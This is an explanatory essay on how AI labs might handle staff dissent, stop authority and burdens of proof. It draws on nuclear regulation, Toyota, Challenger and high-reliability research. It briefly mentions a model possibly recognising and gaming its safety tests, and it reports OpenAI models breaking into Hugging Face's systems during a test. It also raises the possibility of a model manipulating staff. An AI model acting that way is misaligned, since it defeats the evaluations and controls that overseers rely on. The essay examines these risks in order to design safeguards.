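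The NRC's written protections are strong. Managers may not let a filing influence a performance review, and employees who believe they have suffered reprisals can complain to the inspector general, among others. Yet the fear persists, perhaps because such rules can't stop colleagues from labelling someone a troublemaker, which was a common worry in Milliken's interviews. Harrison recommends that the NRC use an ombudsman, or someone with similar skills, to help settle disputes early and talk to each filer afterwards. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug company Pfizer all had an ombudsman.

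### What frontier labs offer

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. The letter followed reports that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. Staff can go to a manager, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline. The company promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith, and recognises that staff have a right to go to the authorities. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

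Anthropic added a narrower reporting channel to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more powerful models. In the October 2024 version, the company committed to let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerns that officer's conduct. It also promised to investigate reports, protect the people who make them and update the board on substantial breaches. Google DeepMind had published no comparable process by the time of the 2025 index, but its staff could use the reporting routes in Google's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation.

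These policies are useful for a researcher who thinks the company has broken a rule, but less so for one who thinks the rule is too weak, or that an experiment is unsafe even though everyone followed the procedure. Suppose a lab requires a model to pass five tests before it gets internet access, and the model passes them all. An evaluator who thinks the model recognised the tests has a serious objection but no breach to report.

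The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general and professional disagreements to a panel of people who understand the subject. Lawyers running a hotline can take a report of a falsified test result, but they are poorly placed to decide whether the test measured the right thing. A lab could form such a panel from its alignment researchers, letting the objector choose at least one member and excluding anyone who worked on the model. If almost everyone at the company works on the same model, it may have to look outside for panel members.

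*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Technical staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve those concerns. At the NRC, a manager can similarly file on an employee's behalf. In a small team, though, colleagues may guess who wrote an objection from the evidence in it.

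### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

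The second ground matters most for dissent because it covers dangers even when no one has broken a rule. The evaluator who thinks the model recognised its tests might qualify, but only if they can connect this to a danger of that size. An engineer outside the safety staff who notices the same thing may not have this protection, although other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct.

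Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They have to update the employee who made the report each month on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. SB 53 comes closer to a dissent channel than most whistleblower laws do, because the company has to keep responding. But the company doesn't have to appoint an independent panel, explain why it rejected an argument or delay the work.

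From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it within three months what they have done or plan to do. People can also report directly to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure tool for this in November 2025. The protection covers more kinds of people than California's, including contractors and job applicants. But it applies only to suspected breaches of the law, so it may not cover an honest disagreement about a lawful experiment.

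The White House has added deadlines but no comparable right to an answer. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, under a voluntary accord, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January 2027. An outside auditor could help dissenters by asking to see rejected objections and checking whether anyone answered them. But a company could meet both deadlines without giving its staff any way to contact the auditor. The standards for internal controls would be a good place to require such a channel.

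### Whether a written answer changes anything

The main criticism of dissent channels is that they let organisations hear objections without acting on them, as George Ball's colleagues did with his objections to the Vietnam War. A formal channel could do this on a larger scale. A dissenter might spend months on a form and be thanked by a senior official, and the organisation would then have a record of having listened. Peck's case and the Kabul message can both be read this way.

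Some of the NRC's own evidence supports the critics. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes from interviews, written comments and other sources. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly worried about how much time it took. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a hearing. That is a reasonable way to treat employees, but processes that never changed a decision would do little to protect people living near a reactor.

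Defenders reply that most of a channel's benefit comes before anyone files an objection. A manager who knows that a filed objection will take weeks of senior people's time and end in a written answer has a reason to address the concern while the draft is still easy to change. The engineer also has a reason to prepare a careful argument. If this is right, the filed cases are the ones that early discussion failed to settle, and the share of them that changed an outcome would understate the benefit.

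The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it well. Harrison notes that the NRC makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and can't measure how many disagreements its staff settle along the way. The same incentive can also lead a manager to keep a likely objector away from the draft to avoid having to give a written answer. The NRC expressly forbids removing someone from a document's list of required signers to stop them from filing an objection.

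A lab could easily collect much more informative evidence than a count of forms. Whenever someone gave notice of an objection, it could save the current version of the plan and later compare it with the version that went ahead. After a year or two, it would know how often plans changed, including in cases that never reached a panel. It could then ask outside experts whether the changes made the experiments safer. This method would still miss doubts that people settled informally, and some of the changes it recorded might be cosmetic ones a manager made to end an argument.

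People outside the original dispute can also consult the written record. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting dozens of regulations, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested non-concurrences filed by the agency's staff. Senators can't easily judge a radiation rule, but they can ask which NRC experts objected to it and how the agency responded. An auditor or board member at an AI company is in much the same position.

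The answer to a dissent should address its argument. According to Harrison's comparison, an FDA decision-maker who goes against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why. A lab could also ask the decision-maker to state which facts they dispute, which risk they accept and what evidence would change their mind. This would make it easier to reopen the case if that evidence appeared. The FDA also improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible to its staff.

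Labs can't copy the NRC's timetable, though, because the suspicious training run in the example would probably end long before a panel's 75 business days were up. The NRC itself has looked for ways to spend less time on less important cases. Harrison recommended letting decision-makers use smaller panels, or no panel when an objection repeats an old one without new evidence, and the agency adopted some of this in 2023.

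A lab could set its deadlines for answering objections by how soon the harm might happen. If someone objects to a run already under way, a named manager might have to decide within hours whether to pause it, and then give a full answer within two weeks. Answering an objection to next year's testing policy could take a month or more.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a separate emergency line for imminent threats, modelled on CRITIC. The US government set up CRITIC in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, the system cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It worked partly because its messages took priority over all other traffic, so a lab that copied it would have to keep ordinary disagreements off the emergency line.

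## Who may stop the work

Because a dangerous experiment can cause harm in minutes and a formal objection can take months to answer, many hazardous workplaces also recognise stop authority, the right of a person or body to halt work without first getting permission. This right is easy to grant, but it is harder to get people to use it and to decide what should happen when one person wants to stop and four colleagues want to continue.

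### Oil platforms, flight decks and reactors

US regulations, published in the eCFR, allow any worker on an offshore oil or gas platform to stop work or refuse a task, without fear of reprisal, if it could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone ordered to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume only when the one person named as holding "ultimate work authority" on the platform decides that there is no danger or that it has passed. That decision must be recorded in writing.

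A lab that copied this wording would exclude many of the doubts it most needs to hear, because a researcher who suspects that a model has learned to cheat can't show that anyone is likely to die. The lab's own rule should therefore name triggers that its staff can recognise, such as an unexplained jump in scores or an attempt to reach a blocked network address. General employment law doesn't solve this problem. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse tasks that they reasonably feared could kill or seriously injure them. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, this lets people refuse their own duties but not halt a whole project.

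Aircraft carriers go further than oil platforms. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), based on the researchers' time aboard American carriers at sea, reports that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty, as well as a right, to suspend flight operations when something was wrong. Events on the deck happen too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Superiors might later review or criticise the decision, but they did not penalise a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one for being right.

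The radiation-protection staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, where Michael Peck later objected to the earthquake risk, had similar power. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) reports that they could halt refuelling if they saw a dangerous practice, and that their managers expected them to. Nobody could appeal, and work resumed only after the staff had resolved the problem and written it up. Each reactor earned about $2.4 million a day at full power, so every hour of delay cost about $100,000. One of the staff admitted that bringing things to a halt was "sometimes pretty sticky". The federal regulator strengthened their position, because it could fine the plant or shut it down if it found the violation first.

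### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

The best-known example of stop authority is the andon cord, a rope above Toyota's assembly lines. The line usually keeps moving when a worker pulls the cord, although Toyota UK's *Andon* says every worker may use it to stop the line, and Hastings-Woodhouse describes the stop as automatic.

Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's own description of what happens when a worker pulls the cord. A numbered lamp lights, and a supervisor hurries to that station to help. The line stops only when it reaches the next "fixed position", where everyone has finished one complete job. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) adds details from a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. The team leader and the worker have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to fix the problem. If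 they succeed, as they do in most cases, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. If they don't, one segment of the line stops, while small stocks of part-built cars keep the neighbouring segments busy for up to about ten minutes.

Waiting for the fixed position prevents new mistakes, because a worker who breaks off halfway through a job may leave a bolt loose. Research has similar stopping points. Virologists have to make their samples safe before they leave the bench, and AI labs save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can stop training at the next save and lose little work. But if the model is already attacking someone else's network, the lab can't wait. The lab therefore needs an immediate stop for a few kinds of danger and an orderly one for everything else.

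The cord is useless if nobody responds when a worker pulls it. Liker and Meier advise companies not to install one until they have enough team leaders to respond. Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, has seen hospitals set up "stop the line" systems for patient safety that send alerts to an email inbox.

In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, with the same kind of cord, pulled it twice a week. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker told Graban that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff and had created team leaders to answer the calls. Ford's finance department then warned the plant that it might abolish the team leader role if the role didn't prove its worth. The plants differed in other ways too, but it is hard to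 believe that Toyota's had a thousand times as many problems.

### Making a stop an ordinary event

Studies of why people carry on with unsafe work mostly find reasons other than a lack of courage. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. It concludes that stopping depends on procedures, colleagues and technical conditions as well as on a worker's willingness, and that a written authority to stop needs the workplace's support.

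*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study of a water company, in which a researcher rode with six pipe repair crews to observe these decisions as they happened. The crews often stopped work. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better equipment or more people. They told the dispatcher what the job needed and drove to the next one. Nobody asked them to justify the decision, and they didn't think it had much to do with safety.

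The company's safety checklists had far less effect. Crews were supposed to cancel a job if they couldn't meet every requirement, but all but one crew said some items were impossible. They carried on, reasoning that whoever took over would face the same conditions. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead to a stop only once. That requirement was for a railway observer at a site beside the tracks, which the company could arrange.

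Crews were more reluctant to stop if they had already dug a hole, if customers had no water or if no other crew was free. Many of the stops were matters of convenience, and leaving a leaking pipe until tomorrow is much easier than halting a project that a company's year depends on. Still, a lab can borrow the idea of giving people other work to go to. It could keep a well-understood job ready for the same computers, so that pausing a suspicious run doesn't leave expensive machines idle. It could also arrange for a second group to examine the run while the first gets on with other work.

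### High-reliability organisations and their critics

The carrier and Diablo Canyon studies came from a Berkeley group that also studied air traffic control. The group wanted to know why some organisations, which researchers now call high-reliability organisations, run very hazardous technology with so few serious failures. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) sets out this puzzle.

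In 1999 the psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues named five habits that these organisations share. One is deference to expertise, which means letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. On the carriers, Rochlin and colleagues saw a steep hierarchy become almost flat during flight operations. Officers planned the next day's flying by arguing in person and by phone, and called on a superior only when they could not agree. As many as a dozen people might listen while others set the machinery that catches landing aircraft, so that somebody would notice a wrong figure. Aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, and there was no record of an aircraft being lost because a setting was wrong.

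Deference to expertise is less useful if all the experts think alike. Paul Schulman, who took part in the Diablo Canyon fieldwork, argued in 1993 that managers are wrong to seek reliability by keeping every procedure, job and line of authority fixed. In his view, the plant was reliable because it managed changes in relationships and practices while keeping some slack. This included "conceptual slack", meaning that members of the organisation analysed the same technology differently and held different theories of cause and effect. An engineer with an unusual theory may notice a fault that colleagues would explain away. Schulman's study is the most direct support from a dangerous workplace for tolerating task conflict, but it covers one plant during a successful period and can't show that the different analyses caused the success.

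The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He thought people on the spot must be free to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but must also follow a central plan as drilled because failures spread quickly. He saw these requirements as contradictory. The Berkeley group's answer is that an aircraft carrier can switch between the two. But its crews learn when to switch through thousands of repetitions, which a lab training a new kind of model has not had.

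In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons, none of which had ever detonated by accident. He found many near misses, some of them caused by the safety measures themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Sagan also warned that people may take less care when they know others are checking, and that officials who fear blame hide mistakes the organisation could learn from.

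Rochlin and colleagues also provide some evidence for the critics. They followed one carrier whose pre-deployment training the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, which went ahead even though the risks were visibly higher. The researchers describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it isn't ready. A sailor could halt a landing, but that right was little help against a schedule senior officers had set. A lab could likewise let any engineer pause a run and still find it nearly impossible to postpone a release.

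### How many people should it take?

If any one person can stop the work, the team will miss few hazards but make many false stops. Requiring several people to agree reduces false stops but lets more hazards through. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed how an organisation's structure combines the errors of individuals who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they extended the analysis to how much agreement a committee should require.

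Suppose that five reviewers independently examine each training run. Each has a 60% chance of objecting to an unsafe run and a 5% chance of objecting to a safe one. If x is the chance that one reviewer objects, the chance that at least one of the five does is

1 − (1 − x)⁵.

For an unsafe run this is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. For a safe run it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Under majority rule, the run stops only if three or more object, which has a probability of

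10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

Under majority rule, the team would halt an unsafe run 68% of the time and a safe one 0.1% of the time, so nearly a third of unsafe runs would go ahead.

To choose between the rules, a team has to put a price on the errors. Let D be the share of unsafe runs that a rule catches and F the share of safe runs that it halts. As before, p is the probability that a run is hazardous, H the harm from a missed hazard and C the cost of a false stop. The average cost per run is

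p(1 − D)H + (1 − p)FC.

If 2% of runs are unsafe, the one-person rule and majority rule cost the same when

H/C = 0.98 × (0.2262 − 0.0012) / [0.02 × (0.9898 − 0.6826)] ≈ 36.

The one-person rule is the better of the two once a missed hazard is more than about 36 times as bad as a false stop. A team can also require two objections to stop a run, which catches 91% of hazards and halts only 2.3% of safe runs. This rule is better than either of the others when a missed hazard is between about 5 and 130 times as bad as a false stop.

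In this example, it may be reasonable to continue despite a single objection, even though a missed hazard would be 100 times as bad as a false stop, because the other four reviewers' silence is evidence too. One objection alone would raise the chance of a hazard from 2% to about 20%. If four equally capable colleagues have examined the same run and found nothing, the chance falls to about 0.8%, lower than it was before anyone looked. Their silence means much less if they never saw the evidence. When only one reviewer has read the network logs, the team should treat that reviewer's objection as putting the chance of a hazard close to 20%. This is a good reason to defer to expertise and to ask the others what they checked before counting their votes.

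### A short pause, then a review

Toyota's cord suggests a better arrangement than any of these, because it separates the call for help from the full stop. Suppose that any one reviewer can trigger a short pause, which costs a fiftieth as much as a false stop. A review then decides whether to halt the run. It upholds 95% of the objections to unsafe runs, and wrongly upholds 5% of the objections to safe ones. Writing D₁ and F₁ for the one-person rule's 0.9898 and 0.2262, the average cost per run is

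p(1 − 0.95D₁)H + (1 − p) × 0.05F₁C + [pD₁ + (1 − p)F₁] × C/50.

The three terms are the losses from missed hazards, false stops and pauses, in that order. This two-stage rule catches 94% of hazards and halts about 1% of safe runs. It has the lowest total loss of the four rules when the loss ratio is between about 3 and 208. Below that range majority rule has a lower loss, and above it the team should let one person stop the run outright.

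The last column of the table uses the earlier example in which a missed hazard is 99 times as costly as a false stop.

| Rule | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs halted | Average cost of 100 runs, in false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can stop the run | 99% | 23% | 24 |
| Any two of five | 91% | 2.3% | 19 |
| Majority (three of five) | 68% | 0.1% | 63 |
| One person pauses, then a review decides | 94% | 1.1% | 13 |

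The team would pause about a quarter of its runs, and more than nine in ten of those pauses would be false alarms. A manager who gets irritated after the third false alarm will therefore destroy a system that is working as designed. According to Lean Blog, the supervisor's reaction at Toyota matters most when a worker has wrongly pulled the cord twice in a row.

The result also depends on a good review. If the review upheld only 80% of the objections to unsafe runs, the loss would rise from 13 to 43, and the team would do better to let one person stop the run without review. A hurried review by people who want to continue could easily be that bad. Columbia's managers took less than two weeks to conclude, wrongly, that the foam strike did not endanger the shuttle.

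Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a two-stage rule for the hypothetical government AI project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to approve the pause as it grew longer. Whoever called the pause might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board a few hours later. One senior employee at a time would be on duty to carry out pauses and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

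The main objection to letting staff pause work immediately is that an employee working for a rival could sabotage the project by repeatedly pausing it. A lab could instead require staff to request a pause and wait for a quick decision, but a dangerous model might do damage in the meantime. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would reduce the risk of sabotage enough to make immediate authority the more cautious choice. A lab could also limit the damage from sabotage by logging who calls each pause.

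### What shared blind spots do to the results

All these figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes won't be independent in a field where many people learned from the same sources. If five reviewers thought exactly alike, every voting rule would perform the same as a single reviewer, catching 60% of hazards and halting 5% of safe runs.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose that 30% of hazards are of a kind that none of the five would recognise. Each reviewer still catches 60% of hazards overall, so each must catch about 86% of the recognisable ones. The team's records on individual reviewers would look the same as before, but the rules would perform very differently:

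| Rule | Hazards caught, independent reviewers | Hazards caught, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 70% |
| Any two of five | 91% | 70% |
| Majority | 68% | 68% |
| One person pauses, then a review decides | 94% | 66% |

The one-person rule now catches hardly more hazards than majority rule does, but still halts 23% of safe runs. It is worth using only if a missed hazard is at least about 680 times as bad as a false stop, compared with 36 times before. The two-stage rule does slightly worse than a majority vote, because reviewers can't examine a danger that nobody has raised.

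A lab might fix this by changing its reviewers, but not by changing its voting rule. Under the one-person rule, a sixth reviewer with the same training would leave the catch rate at 70%, while an equally good one without the blind spot would raise it to 88%. A lab with five experts in model training may therefore gain more from adding a computer-security specialist or an outside evaluator than from adding a sixth model-training expert. Schulman's conceptual slack has the same benefit.

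Sagan's worry about people relying on each other matters less when any one reviewer can stop the work. If having colleagues made five independent reviewers so careless that each caught only 40% of hazards, the one-person rule would still catch 92%, while majority rule would catch only 32%.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one member of a group can act for all of them, the member whose judgement is furthest from the rest is likely to make the decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

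Each person in the example estimates the value of acting without selfishness or bias, but with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that publishing would do one unit of harm, and that people's estimates follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of one unit. A scientist deciding alone would wrongly publish 16% of the time. If four scientists can each publish, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

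Bostrom and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any member can block an action. If a training run would do one unit of good and any of five people can cancel it, the chance that at least one wrongly does so is again 58%. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council has this power over its resolutions, and any deputy in the Polish parliament once had it over legislation. The 23% of false stops under the one-person rule is another instance of the curse.

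"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people who can each act alone become less willing to do so. They should first pool their evidence. If they still disagree, each can judge the decision as if everyone else had reached the opposite view, and require a stronger case before acting. They can also accept a group decision even if they still think it is wrong. In the paper's model, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

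That doesn't justify majority rule on a safety team, because the model gives a unit of harm and a unit of benefit equal weight. In the example where a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false stop, majority rule performs worst of the four. The choice of voters can also distort a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the means, so a vote among those who can will favour going ahead. Similarly, a vote among a lab's staff leaves out people who refused to join or resigned because they thought the work too dangerous.

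The curse is also milder for actions that people can undo. A mistaken one-hour pause wastes an hour, but nobody can recall a published recipe for a virus. One person's judgement should therefore be enough to pause a run, but not to release a model or publish a dangerous result.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves provide the strongest evidence against a general principle of conformity. They concede that history may not support it, since lone dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. In defence of the principle, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential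 that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Such a bias could also do some good in a lab whose staff rarely dare to stop anything. If its reviewers object to far fewer runs than their private doubts would justify, urging them to conform would make matters worse.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to restarting work. If any of five managers can order a restart, the most optimistic one will decide when the danger is over. The offshore rules avoid this by giving the decision to one named person. That person can still be biased, so a lab would do well to choose someone who isn't responsible for the project's schedule.

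## Acting before the dispute is settled

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a conference call about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

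Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their case until they saw it was having no effect. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol rejoined the call to say so. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

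Boisjoly later told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that the engineers in effect had to prove that launching was unsafe. In an ordinary flight review, the contractor had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund gave similar testimony, saying that Thiokol had looked for a way to prove that the seals would fail and couldn't find one.

### Who has to prove what

A default rule determines what happens while people still disagree. A usable rule specifies who must prove what, by when, and what happens if they can't. On the call the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove the danger by morning, or the shuttle would fly. Nobody had written this rule down or agreed to it beforehand.

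The evidence on the table was too thin to prove much. The engineers could point to bad seal damage on the coldest flight, but Marshall's managers could point to damage on a launch at 75°F. The commission later compared all the flights, including those with no damage. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged seals, and so did all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was

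C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because it is easier to choose the dividing line after an accident. None of the flights had taken place anywhere near freezing either. Still, it would have been ample reason to wait if the managers had needed to show that the launch was safe.

They couldn't have shown that from the shuttle's record. If every flight has the same chance q of ending in disaster, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, a record of n straight successes rules out any q that would make that run less than 5% likely.

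| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which was compatible with losing one flight in eight or nine. An AI lab that tests a model 100 times and sees no dangerous behaviour can't rule out a rate of 3%. Even that 3% figure assumes the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it recognises them.

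When evidence is this scarce, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. The choice of default, whether to continue or stop, therefore decides many disputes in advance. A team that demanded certainty about safety would never run an experiment, so it has to set the burden as a probability. In the earlier example, where a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false stop, people who want to continue have to show that the chance of danger is below 1%.

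### Two readings of the Challenger decision

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the usual lesson that they had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule.

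NASA and Thiokol had found damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, so the next instance looked less alarming. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, flying with some seal damage was the accepted position, and NASA expected numbers from anyone who wanted to change an accepted position. Boisjoly had none for a launch in freezing weather. He could only say that the cold was a move "away from goodness". Vaughan argued that the managers held Boisjoly's doubt to their usual standard of evidence, which it could not meet.

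If the commission is right, a team mainly needs to protect its engineers from pressure. But on Vaughan's account, conscientious managers under no unusual pressure could make the same mistake, so the team also has to decide in advance what to do about a serious doubt that nobody can quantify. A lab has good reason to prepare for both, because a researcher who suspects a new kind of behaviour in a model will rarely have numbers to support the suspicion.

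The call also shows how people can get round a default rule that favours caution. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so the managers who wanted to fly had to get the objection withdrawn. Thiokol's written reversal contained no new test results. The officials above Marshall who gave the final approval never learned of the dispute. A lab could guard against this by asking anyone who withdraws a safety objection to write down what they have learned since raising it, and sending that note to whoever makes the final decision.

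### Safeguards for a danger nobody can rule out

Labs try to avoid last-minute arguments of this kind by setting capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability so dangerous that a lab must put certain safeguards in place before it releases or continues developing a model that has it. People can agree on a threshold more calmly when no particular model or launch date is at stake. But test results are often ambiguous, so a lab also needs a rule for models that may have crossed a threshold.

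Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had help from Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security around the model.

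This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to do without the safeguards. Anthropic could act while its staff still disagreed about how dangerous Opus 4 was. It helped that the downside was fairly small. If the safeguards turned out to be unnecessary, Anthropic would have spent engineering time and blocked some legitimate questions, but it would still have released the model.

The same standard had greater consequences for OpenAI in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August,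 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this threshold. It had come to that conclusion the night before.

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that this may have been the first time a frontier lab publicly slowed a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

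After further investigation, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. If the company had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have kept developing a Critical model under the weaker controls.

### Arguing about the threshold instead

When a threshold is vague, people disagree about whether it has been crossed. In July 2026, before the finding on Astra, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took this as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, one level lower, at "High".

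People could agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about the rating. The models had found unknown flaws and broken into a real company's systems without human direction. But it is partly a matter of opinion whether those systems were "hardened", as the definition requires, and how many systems count as "many". People also have a motive to read these words narrowly if they know a Critical rating will hold up their work, or broadly if they want the work to stop.

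A vague threshold is still better than none, because it narrows the argument and lets everyone know what the lab will do once the question is answered. A lab can narrow the argument further by listing events that count as crossing the threshold and need little interpretation. For example, it could treat any model that has entered another organisation's systems without permission as above the threshold until evaluators show otherwise. Thresholds that depend on opinion are harder to fix. This was part of METR's complaint about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, in which the answer to whether a model could replace a junior researcher changed when the company asked again.

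Anthropic gave this kind of ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Models were coming close enough to the thresholds that the company couldn't easily show they were safe, but the evidence of danger wasn't strong enough to persuade governments or other companies to act. The original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The new version replaced that commitment with a promise to delay development if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that it has catastrophic risks under control. Anthropic makes no such promise if its rivals are close behind, arguing that pausing alone could leave the most advanced work to less careful companies.

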